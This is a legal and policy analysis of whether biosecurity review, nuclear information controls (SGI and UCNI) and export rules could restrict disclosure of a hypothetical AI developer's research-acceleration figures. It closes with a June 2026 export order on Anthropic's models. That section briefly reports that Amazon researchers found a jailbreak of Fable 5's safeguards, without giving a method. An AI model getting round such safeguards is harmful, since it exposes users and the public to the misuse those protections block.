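Fouchier still could not send his paper to *Science*, because the Dutch government insisted that he needed an export license. European Union rules require a license to send listed technology with civilian and military uses outside the Union, even by email, but exempt "basic scientific research". *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes the case as the first in Europe in which a scientist needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

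Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export license, as CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported. He risked up to six years in prison. He eventually applied, and the government granted the license in late April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

Erasmus then challenged the license requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In July 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling, finding that Erasmus had no case because it had already received its license. The courts therefore never settled whether the work was exempt basic research. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said that most people assumed scientists still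 needed a license. He also noted that Fouchier had sometimes called the work fundamental and at other times said it was aimed at preventing or treating bird flu.

Enemark proposes a "permit for targeted export", which would let a government approve disclosure to selected recipients when it can't tell whether the benefits of publication outweigh the risks. This would give officials an option between censorship and full publication, but they would still have to agree on who should receive the information.

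The documented effects on research are mostly delays. *Science* published Fouchier's paper in June 2012, about eight months after the board's first review, and in the meantime he told a London conference that he couldn't share the full details. Leading flu researchers agreed in January to suspend work on making H5N1 more transmissible, and Gottron and Shea reported that the pause was still in effect in July. Both the publication dispute and concern about laboratory accidents contributed to the pause. *Nature*'s editors decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers.

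Secrecy also harmed the board. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, writes that the confidential review led to leaks and false reports, which members could not correct without breaking confidentiality. She wanted an independent presidential commission to replace the board. These accounts don't measure how many studies scientists abandoned or never proposed, which could be the larger harm.

### What carries over to AI companies

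The NSF could write a review period into Adleman's grant, and the biosecurity board could ask editors to wait. Larkfield pays for its own research and can announce the results on its website, so the government can't delay publication through grant conditions or journal editors. It could still ask Larkfield to submit reports for voluntary review. This is more practical than it would be in a large academic field because few companies do the most advanced AI research. But the government would need reviewers as capable as the NSA's cryptographers, and they would have to work quickly, because sixty days is a long delay for figures that go out of date within months.

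Companies also have different incentives from academics. Fouchier needed to publish his methods, while Larkfield profits from keeping its method secret. Voluntary review would therefore add little protection for the method itself. Review could be more useful for the supporting data, where a reviewer might notice a task description that revealed the technique. But a reviewer looking for dangerous disclosures wouldn't necessarily notice that Larkfield had left out unfavorable results.

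The board's original plan to publish the findings and withhold the methods is a reasonable model for Larkfield's report. The public would see the headline measure, but only someone with access to the supporting data could check it. Larkfield could show the data to chosen auditors under a nondisclosure agreement. This would be easier for Larkfield than for the virologists, because it wouldn't have to worry about countries withholding virus samples. If any auditors were foreign, however, Larkfield might run into the same trouble with export rules, which can be stricter about private sharing than about full publication.

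## Safeguards Information and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information

Federal law already forbids some private companies to disclose unclassified documents that they wrote themselves. For example, the operator of a nuclear power plant writes the plan for defending it, but can face civil and criminal penalties for showing that plan to an unauthorized person. The plan is Safeguards Information (SGI), a category that Congress created in 1980 by adding section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. A year later Congress added section 148, which covers Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI).

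SGI mostly concerns how civilian plants guard themselves, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, enforces the rules. UCNI concerns nuclear programs with military purposes, and the Department of Energy controls it. Neither category includes the weapons data that is secret from creation. For Larkfield, the main difference is that SGI rules restrict companies' own information, while UCNI rules restrict information that belongs to the government or came from it. A law modeled on SGI could therefore stop Larkfield from publishing its quarterly report, while one modeled on UCNI would not.

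### Section 147 and private security plans

Section 147, as it appears in the U.S. Code, covers detailed information about how a licensee or license applicant guards and accounts for nuclear material. It also covers the location of equipment vital to a plant's safety. *Protection of Safeguards Information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives examples such as alarm layouts, guards' patrol routes, lock combinations, and the arrival times of forces that would respond to an attack.

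Under section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can restrict information on a sensitive subject only if it determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm to public health and safety or to national security "by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". The NRC therefore can't restrict a document merely because it would alarm the public. The act also bars the NRC from restricting information beyond what a law authorizes. Classification, by contrast, requires only identifiable damage to national security, however that damage would arise.

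The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Safeguards Information* sets out the agency's authority to impose requirements on anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" SGI. The word "produces" means the requirements can cover a company's own documents, which CUI controls do not. Civil penalties apply to any violator, "whether or not a licensee", so a former guard who leaked a patrol schedule could be fined. Violators can also face criminal penalties.

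The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Safeguards Information Security Program* (2014), an internal directive, lets only trained and certified people designate information as SGI on the agency's behalf. They must renew their certification every year. Licensees also mark their own documents, and the first page must name the person who made the designation.

A person can read SGI without a security clearance, but must have a "need to know" connected with their official, contractual or licensee duties, and must undergo an FBI criminal records check and a background check covering employment, education and references. Members of Congress, governors and police officers are exempt from the checks but must still have a need to know. Under the 2014 directive, an outsider who qualifies must read the documents on NRC property while someone watches, and can't copy or remove them without approval.

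The NRC's rule requires officials to remove information from the SGI category once it no longer meets the criteria. Schedules for nuclear shipments lose their protection ten days after the last shipment in a series. Leaked information remains protected. If a newspaper prints SGI, the directive instructs staff to answer "no comment", and it treats the fact that SGI has appeared in public as SGI.

In 2004, auditors from the NRC Office of the Inspector General found the program's benefit "unclear" and identified cases in which NRC and licensee staff gave SGI to unauthorized people, according to the office's 2012 report. The 2012 audit credited the agency with improvements, including a directive specifically for SGI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed revising the handling rules as part of a wider effort to reduce burdens on the nuclear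 industry, with comments due by July 27.

### Section 148 and the government's own information

Section 148, titled *Dissemination of unclassified information* in the U.S. Code, covers the design of facilities that produce or use nuclear material, the security of those facilities and their material, and weapon designs that the Department of Energy has declassified. Its harm test closely follows the one for SGI but adds the illegal production of nuclear weapons to the list of harms. In 1983 Congress narrowed the section to atomic energy defense programs.

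The department's rule limits UCNI to government information, while section 148 itself refers only to "unclassified information". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022) defines government information as facts or concepts that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. Such information keeps that status when the government gives it to a private person, so a contractor that receives the design of a government enrichment plant must protect it. UCNI rules would not apply to an engineer who worked out a similar design without government help, although other parts of the Atomic Energy Act might.

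The Secretary of Energy decides which kinds of information qualify and records the decisions in written guidance. Reviewing officials, who must pass a test every three years, apply the guidance to particular documents. The rule exempts basic scientific information and personal health data. It also forbids officials to control a document that is already widely available to the public, though they may control the same information in another document. The NRC's "no comment" policy has no such exception for widely available documents.

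Most readers of UCNI must have an official or government-authorized reason and belong to an eligible group, such as federal and state employees, contractors, congressional staff or members of advisory committees. Some noncitizens qualify, and the rule doesn't require a background check. Anyone else, including a journalist, can apply in writing for limited access to specific information. The department must decide within 30 days or give a date by which it will. It considers how sensitive the information is and how likely the applicant is to leak it or use it illegally. A successful applicant may not share the information with anyone.

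Section 148 sets a maximum civil penalty of $100,000 per violation, which the 2022 edition of the rule raised to $278,786. Criminal penalties also apply. The Federation of American Scientists, usually a critic of unclassified markings, observed that UCNI was unusual among them because it was based on a statute and had fairly exact guidelines on what it covered.

### Safeguards against overuse

Both sections require officials to apply only the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public and national security. Neither allows them to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress. If someone challenges a decision in court, the judge considers the question afresh instead of deferring to the agency, as in a FOIA lawsuit.

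The UCNI rule also forbids officials to use the marking to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The NRC's detailed rule for SGI has no such ban, and it deliberately protects some embarrassing facts by restricting the parts of inspection reports that disclose uncorrected weaknesses in a plant's defenses. This is reasonable, because a saboteur could exploit those weaknesses whether or not they also embarrass the owner. The NRC can consider releasing a finding once the plant has fixed the problem, but this means that a plant that delays repairs also keeps the finding secret for longer.

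Congress originally required quarterly reports on how the agencies used these powers. The NRC's duty to report quarterly on each SGI regulation and order lapsed in May 2000. In 2013 Congress removed the UCNI reporting requirement from section 148, although the department's own rule still required the reports in 2022. The NRC must still report to Congress when it issues a new SGI regulation or order, explaining why the restriction is necessary and what alternatives it considered. That report gives Congress a chance to object to a new category, but it does not cover how freely officials and companies mark documents afterward.

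### What outsiders could check after 2001

The NRC used to publish the results of security inspections at nuclear plants alongside its safety findings. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, it took its website offline and removed many documents, and in August 2004 it stopped publishing the security results. It still published safety findings, such as a faulty pump, but people living near a plant could no longer find out whether it had failed a security inspection.

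In 2006 the agency restored part of this information when it began releasing the cover letters of security inspection reports. These letters indicate whether inspectors found problems and broadly how serious they were, but don't describe them. The agency also publishes a yearly report to Congress with totals for the industry. The public thus gets something like Larkfield's headline measure without the supporting data. A reader can tell that a plant has a problem but can't judge whether the inspectors rated its severity correctly.

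A study of spent fuel led to a more open dispute. Reactors keep used fuel in deep pools of water, and some scientists had warned that terrorists could drain a pool and start a fire that would release large amounts of radiation. Congress asked the National Academies to investigate. They delivered a classified report in summer 2004 and prepared a public version, but the NRC objected that the draft contained sensitive security information. The two sides negotiated for months. In March 2005, before the public version was published, the NRC sent Congress its own response, which disputed some of the study's conclusions.

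The academies published their version in April. It concluded that an attack could cause such a fire under some conditions, and it recommended rearranging the fuel and installing water sprays. It also found that restrictions on sharing information were slowing efforts to fix the problem, partly because the NRC and the industry could not easily exchange analyses. The main conclusions reached the public, and some of the withheld details might well have helped an attacker. But the NRC was both a subject of the study and the judge of what the study could disclose. For several weeks the agency could publicly criticize the conclusions while the academies could not publish the evidence for them.

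San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group near the Diablo Canyon plant in California, went to court to try to examine the evidence behind such conclusions. The plant's owner wanted to store spent fuel in dry casks, and the NRC had refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on them. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the agency could not dismiss the question altogether. NRC staff then produced an assessment that found no significant impact, but it rested partly on analyses that the public could not read. The group asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could see and challenge the sensitive material. The NRC refused, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal.

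The NRC has a procedure for giving SGI to opponents in its hearings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the originator of the information decides whether the person asking needs to know it. If NRC staff also hold a copy, they decide instead, and the hearing's presiding officer settles any dispute. A plant operator may therefore be the first to decide whether a critic can see its documents. The presiding officer is an important check on the operator, but the Mothers for Peace case shows that the agency can refuse to hold the closed hearing at all.

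### An AI version of section 147

A law that applied the same approach to AI might read as follows:

> The agency shall prohibit the unauthorized disclosure of information that details a covered developer's (1) arrangements for protecting model weights, code and computing facilities, or (2) training techniques, code or design know-how that would let another developer reproduce a major gain in capability, if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm to public safety or national security by making the theft, copying or sabotage of an advanced AI model much more likely. The agency shall impose only the restrictions needed to prevent that harm. Nobody may use this section to hide a violation of law, an error or an embarrassing result.

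The first clause follows section 147 closely. The second draws on section 148, which covers the design of nuclear facilities and counts illegal production of nuclear weapons as a harm. Section 147 has no counterpart to it because that section protects information about a plant's security, not about how to build one. The final sentence adapts the UCNI ban on concealment. That ban would matter more in an AI law than it does in section 148, because companies would be marking their own documents.

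Larkfield's security arrangements fit the draft best, though they don't appear in its quarterly report. A list of the employees who can copy the model weights, or a description of how Larkfield detects intruders, would be as useful to a thief as a guard's patrol route.

The technical method fits the second clause. Larkfield already wants to keep it secret, so the law would matter more to a developer that likes to publish its methods, or to an employee who wants to take one to a competitor. The law would also need a way to end control once rivals have the method. If it followed the NRC's "no comment" policy, Larkfield's researchers could be unable to discuss a technique that everyone else in the field already uses.

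Among the supporting data, the law would cover task descriptions that reveal the technique, but generally not the ratings, the definitions behind them or the staff survey. But under the NRC's directive, harmless pieces of information can become SGI when one document combines them. The hours and computing power for 5,000 tasks might show where Larkfield's agents save the most time, and so hint at how the technique works. That could be a legitimate concern in a particular case, but an official could make a similar argument for restricting all of almost any detailed dataset.

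The marking rules could make this worse, because the NRC requires portion marks only on correspondence such as cover letters, not on the attachments. An AI law should require portion marks throughout a document. Otherwise, Larkfield could mark a whole appendix because of one task description.

SGI's access rules would also make the figures hard to check. To test the ratings, a researcher would have to rate a sample of tasks herself, take notes and redo the calculations. She could hardly do this while someone watched her read and stopped her from copying anything. The background to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2008 rule describes a separate category with lighter controls, "Safeguards Information—Modified Handling", which covers security measures for less dangerous materials. An AI agency could use a similar category to let approved researchers work with the supporting data on their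 own secure computers.

The headline measure would fall outside the draft because it doesn't help anyone get past a guard, copy a technique or damage a data center. A government official might reply that a high figure attracts spies and so makes theft more likely. That is possible, but the same reasoning would let the NRC restrict disclosure of a reactor's power output, since a saboteur might prefer a large plant. Section 147 avoids this problem by covering only detailed security information. The draft also requires detail, so it would exclude the headline measure however much the measure might encourage thieves.

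Congress could remove that obstacle with the same sweeping wording that would let officials mark everything as CUI. Or it could name a different harm, such as provoking a foreign government to speed up its own AI program. Such a law would restrict true statements because of what people might conclude from them, which neither section 147 nor section 148 does, and it would raise harder constitutional questions.

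### The missing license

SGI controls depend on a licensing system that doesn't exist for AI developers. Nobody may operate a commercial reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the agency knows which companies hold sensitive plans. It also requires them to write those plans. Under an inspection procedure in the NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, inspectors determine whether a licensee's system for protecting SGI actually prevents unauthorized disclosure.

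The definition of SGI also depends on licensing. SGI rules can bind a person without a license, but only if the information concerns the security of a licensee or applicant. Larkfield needs no federal license to train a model. An AI law would therefore have to define a "covered developer" another way, perhaps by the computing power it uses, and give an agency the staff and authority to inspect such developers.

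*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that draws on nuclear and other security regimes, describes a possible AI Safety and Security Institute, which Congress would create within the Commerce Department. High-risk developers would register their models, submit security plans for approval and undergo inspections, and the institute could suspend the operations of those that broke the rules. According to the study, this would be the strongest of its options against foreign intelligence services, but also the most expensive for industry. The other options are security conditions for selling AI to the government, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation.

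Security plans submitted to such an institute would closely resemble SGI, and a confidentiality clause could easily protect them. The quarterly report is different because the institute would exist to check Larkfield's security, not the speed of its research. If Congress restricted the report without also requiring Larkfield to produce one, the company could avoid the restriction by not measuring its research acceleration.

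## Whether export-control definitions reach AI progress measures

Export rules already apply to unclassified information that a private company wrote itself, with or without a government contract. A Larkfield engineer may need the government's permission to email the design of an advanced chip to a colleague in Shanghai, even though Larkfield paid for the design. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them.

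BIS could use the EAR to restrict Larkfield's technical method, although no entry on its control list clearly covers the method now. The headline measure doesn't meet the EAR's definition of technology, so BIS couldn't restrict it even by adding a new entry to the list.

### When a company needs a license

BIS's *Part 772*, which contains the EAR's definitions, describes technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as repairing it. The information can take the form of a blueprint, a formula, a table or a conversation, so Larkfield can't avoid the rules by calling a design manual a progress report. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the regulations' scope, excludes information that doesn't meet the definition from all of the EAR except some rules on foreign boycotts.

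Most technology that falls under the EAR can go abroad without a license. License requirements usually come from the Commerce Control List, a public list with ten categories. Each entry has a code, such as 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99. Companies can send them to most countries without a license, unless the recipient or the intended use triggers a separate restriction.

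Under the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, which reproduces the EAR's wording, technology controls apply only to technology "required" for a listed item. Part 772 limits this to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a product that is listed only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 MHz with methods A, B and C, and adding D and E takes the product past 400 MHz. Only D and E are required technology, although the manufacturer can't make the product without the other three.

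Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release can be a conversation, a document or an inspection that reveals the technology. For example, a Larkfield engineer in San Francisco who explains a technique to a Chinese citizen on a work visa is exporting it to China, and needs a license if the technique is on the list for China. If her colleague were a permanent resident of the United States, the rule would not apply because he would not be a foreign person. If he had been born in China but had since become a Canadian citizen, the export would be to Canada.

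Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A foreign employee with permission to open a code folder has therefore received nothing until he opens it.

### Five pieces of information

The table shows how these tests apply to information that Larkfield keeps secret. The last column shows how they would apply if BIS added an entry for methods of training AI agents to work unsupervised for long periods.

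| Information | Position now | With an entry for training methods |
|---|---|---|
| "Research ran 1.4 times as fast" | Not technology | Still not technology |
| Table of benchmark scores | Usually not technology | Usually still not technology |
| Experiment showing which training change produced a gain | Probably technology, but not on the list | Controlled if the change takes agents past the entry's threshold |
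| Source code for that change | Subject to the EAR, but not on the list | Controlled if BIS also lists the software |
| Model weights | Probably technology; BIS reportedly repealed the entry written for them | Not covered by an entry for methods alone |

The definition covers only information necessary for making or using an item. Larkfield's speed-up figure might encourage a rival, but the rival can develop agents without seeing it.

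Benchmark scores usually fall outside the definition for the same reason. They describe how well a finished model performs. That changes if each row in a table of scores describes a different version of the model and lists the training data and settings that produced its score, because the table then records a set of experiments. Part 772 counts design methodology and engineering analysis as development technology, and a reader could work out Larkfield's from the rows. A general description of how Larkfield's agents fit into its research would be safer, because the EAR exclude "non-proprietary system descriptions".

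Suppose Larkfield tries three changes to its training and finds that only one lets agents work for days without supervision. A rival could use a description of the successful change to build it without trying the two that failed, so the description is probably "technology" under the EAR. The bare fact that the second change worked probably isn't. Larkfield couldn't argue that it had only improved an existing model, because the EAR treats a modified design as a new item. For now, it could send the full description to most countries without a license because the EAR's control list has no matching entry.

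The same applies to the code for the change. The deemed-export rule includes source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, which computers run. Because the control list puts software and technology in separate groups, BIS would probably need one entry for the code and another for a written account of the method.

The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to model weights is probably a release of technology. BIS once wrote an entry for model weights, but Larkfield's quarterly report doesn't contain any.

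A company can also need a license for something that isn't on the list. BIS can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

### Publishing as a way out

Larkfield could avoid these controls by publishing its method. Unclassified technology stops being subject to the EAR once it is publicly available without restrictions on further dissemination, and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists posting on an open website as one way to make it so. Larkfield could put its training code online without a license and then discuss it with anyone.

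The company doesn't have to keep foreigners from reading the first copy, either. Guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explained that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The guidance concerned a scientist sending a paper to a foreign journal, and the current rule likewise excludes manuscripts that authors submit intending to publish them.

The publication must still be lawful in other respects. An employee who posts Larkfield's code without permission may be breaking trade secret law, and a defense contract may forbid the company to publish results produced under it.

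Private sharing gets no such exemption. If BIS added the entry for training methods, Larkfield might need a license to show its code to a British auditor under a nondisclosure agreement, but it could publish the same code without a license, even though publishing is riskier. The bird flu researchers had a similar problem, because export controls took effect when they agreed to leave out their methods.

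The exclusion for fundamental research, which the EAR define much as Directive 189 does, is less useful to Larkfield. A company's research can qualify, but BIS brings the results back under the EAR once the company decides to keep them proprietary. The exclusion also covers only the results of research. If a French academic on a visa studies controlled code that Larkfield gives her, the code remains controlled even if her findings are fundamental research.

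Researchers don't lose the exclusion just by submitting a paper for voluntary government review. If they then publish it in line with the review's outcome, the EAR still treat the work as intended for publication. A system like the NSA's review of cryptography papers could therefore operate for AI without turning every reviewed paper into controlled technology.

BIS has limited the publication exclusion before. Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR after publication, as do computer files posted online that a machine tool can use directly to make a firearm's frame or receiver. BIS could write a similar exception for ready-to-run AI training code. That would be a restriction on the originator, and Larkfield could challenge it under the First Amendment.

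### The control on model weights

BIS created entry 4E091 in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited exports of advanced chips. The legal news site JD Supra reported that the entry covered the "parameters", or weights, of AI models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, and that companies needed a license to export them anywhere in the world. The entry left out models whose weights were already widely available. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also left out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they exceeded the computing threshold. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use a license exception to export to places not under an arms embargo.

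The rule also applied to weights produced abroad using controlled American chips, including weights later fine-tuned or compressed. But the entry listed only parameters, so even in full force it would not have covered a description of their training method or figures on AI progress.

Companies had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025. On May 13, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded from then on. However, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found a year later that Commerce had only started to rescind it, so the rule remained legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

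Replacing the rule took longer than planned. Commerce sent a draft replacement to other agencies in February 2026 but withdrew it on March 13, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. The law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) reported that BIS intended to formally rescind the old rule by the end of the fiscal year in September. In mid-August, the regulations still contained the provision on foreign-made model weights.

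An interim rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it restores earlier license requirements for advanced chips and adds controls on data centers that offer Chinese companies remote access to them. The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that Commerce has formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. A complete repeal would remove 4E091, the entry for model weights. But the BIS announcement (2026) discusses chips and servers without mentioning model weights, so a company would be wise to check the current control list before assuming the entry is gone. Commerce had already stopped enforcing the entry before anyone had to comply with it.

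### Writing an entry for technical methods

BIS could control AI training methods without a new statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4817) requires the government to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security and to control their export. Officials must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process includes public notice and comment. Commerce can also impose "interim controls" under the act, a power it cited in its letter to Anthropic. Separately, the EAR provide temporary codes, such as 0E521 for technology, for use while officials decide where an item belongs on the control list.

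Larkfield's technique could qualify for export control as long as nobody else had it. If a Chinese developer had already found it, the case for control would be much weaker, as it would have been under the Corson panel's criteria.

An entry might read:

> "Technology" "required" for the "development" of an AI agent that can complete, without human help, at least half of a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take a skilled researcher 40 hours or more.

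Suppose Larkfield's ordinary methods, such as cleaning its data and using standard training software, produce agents that can manage 30-hour tasks, and the new technique raises this to 45 hours. As with the 400 MHz product, the entry would control the new technique but not the ordinary methods. It would also cover any task descriptions in the supporting data that revealed the technique, but not the ratings, the staff survey or the headline measure.

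The threshold would be hard to enforce because the industry has no standard way to measure how much research an agent can do. Larkfield could choose harder tasks so that its agent completed only 45 percent of them. Computing power, which BIS used for 4E091, is easier to measure. But a clever training technique might need little of it, and a model trained with a lot of it may still be unable to do research.

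BIS could instead name the technique. Companies would then know more clearly what to protect, but the control list is public, so any foreign developer could learn from the entry which technique was worth finding. The entry might also become outdated while officials were still collecting comments and settling the wording.

The entry also wouldn't stop Larkfield from publishing the method unless BIS changed the publication exclusion. Larkfield wants to keep the method secret anyway, so the entry would mainly limit which Larkfield employees and auditors could see it.

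BIS would have to rewrite the definition of "technology" to control the headline measure. A definition broad enough to include "research ran 1.4 times as fast" would be hard to confine to AI, because companies in every industry publish figures that might encourage a foreign competitor.

### Technical data under the arms rules

The State Department has its own export rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). They cover "technical data", broadly the information required to design, develop, produce, operate or repair a "defense article" on the United States Munitions List. As under the EAR, the information must be connected with a listed item, but the items on this list are military.

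Larkfield's technique for training research agents isn't technical data merely because a weapons maker could use it. If Larkfield adapted the technique to build a missile guidance system, the details of that work could be technical data. Under Part 772, for example, unclassified technology for making a part that falls under the EAR generally stays under the EAR even if the part goes into a military aircraft on the Munitions List.

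The headline measure wouldn't be technical data either. The ITAR exclude general descriptions of a defense article and basic marketing information about what it does, so even a weapons maker could usually describe its product's performance in broad terms.

If the government added advanced AI agents to the Munitions List, the method could become technical data, and publishing it would then be riskier than under the EAR. The ITAR also exclude public-domain information, but Meyer invoked the law behind them against the cryptographers in 1977.

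### Limits on foreign staff

Because a conversation at work can be an export, a control on training methods would affect AI companies even if they never sent the methods abroad. Commerce had to deal with this problem when it eased its order against Anthropic in late June 2026. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the letter specifically exempted Anthropic's foreign national employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Without that exemption, the company might have needed permission for those employees to work on its own model.

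Suppose Larkfield has a team of 20 researchers who share code and meetings. Eight are foreign persons: three Chinese citizens, two Indian, two French and one Canadian. Under a new entry, Larkfield would have to check the license rules for four countries. Until it got any licenses it needed, it would have to keep the affected researchers away from the technique, perhaps by splitting up the code folders and holding separate meetings. The other 12 would also work more slowly, since they could no longer ask the affected researchers for help with it.

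Figures for foreign-born staff would overstate how many people such a control affects. Naturalized citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR, and the license requirement for everyone else depends on their country. But a company would still have to find out each employee's citizenship and immigration status. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the June order to say that it might collect citizenship and nationality data, although that change concerned users of its models.

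Security is a real reason to accept these drawbacks. Someone who has learned a technique can take it home without copying a file. A foreign government may also be able to pressure its own citizens more easily, especially if their families still live there. But nationality is a crude predictor of who will leak. American employees can sell secrets too, and a researcher whom Larkfield shuts out of the most interesting work may leave for a foreign competitor and take everything else he knows.

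### What a license file would tell Congress

If Larkfield applied for a license to share the technique with its foreign staff, it would have to describe the technology to Commerce. The Export Control Reform Act generally requires the department to withhold license applications and related information from the public unless it determines that release is in the national interest. Commerce would therefore probably deny a FOIA request for the file.

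Congress has much better access. The act bars the department from withholding the information from Congress or GAO, and a committee responsible for export controls can obtain it at the request of its chair or senior minority member. The committee may not disclose confidential material unless its full membership decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The minority party can therefore see the information without the majority's consent but can't publish confidential material on its own.

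These files would still be a poor source of information about AI research acceleration. Congress would learn from an application what technology Larkfield wanted to share and with whom, but Larkfield wouldn't have to include the speed-up or the ratings behind it. If Larkfield kept the technique away from foreign persons, it wouldn't have to apply at all.

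## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the National Law Review (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular advanced AI model. The order shows how fast the government can restrict a private company's unclassified technology, although it did not concern figures on AI research acceleration.

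### From release to reversal

Anthropic released both models on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public, with extra safeguards to block requests related to hacking.

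Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. Anthropic announced the shutdown that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

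Anthropic's technical staff spent the next two weeks in talks with officials. On June 26 Lutnick eased the order in a second letter, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the full restriction for four more days, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

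Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

### A rule for one company

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without a draft rule or public comments. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

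Speed is a good reason to have this power. If a company is about to ship something dangerous abroad, officials can't spend months collecting comments. But a letter to one company leaves its competitors free to sell a similar product, and they may never learn that the restriction exists. In this case competitors found out because Anthropic announced the order within hours and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

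Members of Congress knew little more than the public. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They were relying on public accounts and outside experts even to work out which regulation he had used. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade him to lift the restriction. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the Export Control Reform Act requires when officials identify an emerging technology.

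### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and neither fits the order well. One, section 744.22 of the EAR, concerns exports that might help military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason. But he restricted foreign nationals from every country, including countries such as France. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, he also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

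The other provision allows Commerce to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before.

Even if both provisions applied, Commerce would have to show that using a model remotely is an export. Suppose a Canadian programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to fix some code. Her request goes to a server in the United States and an answer comes back, but she never receives the model's weights or source code. If she were in Boston, Commerce would have to call the exchange a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code.

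Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the model. Controls on the weights are the easiest to justify, because the weights are the technology itself. But since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its ordinary users.

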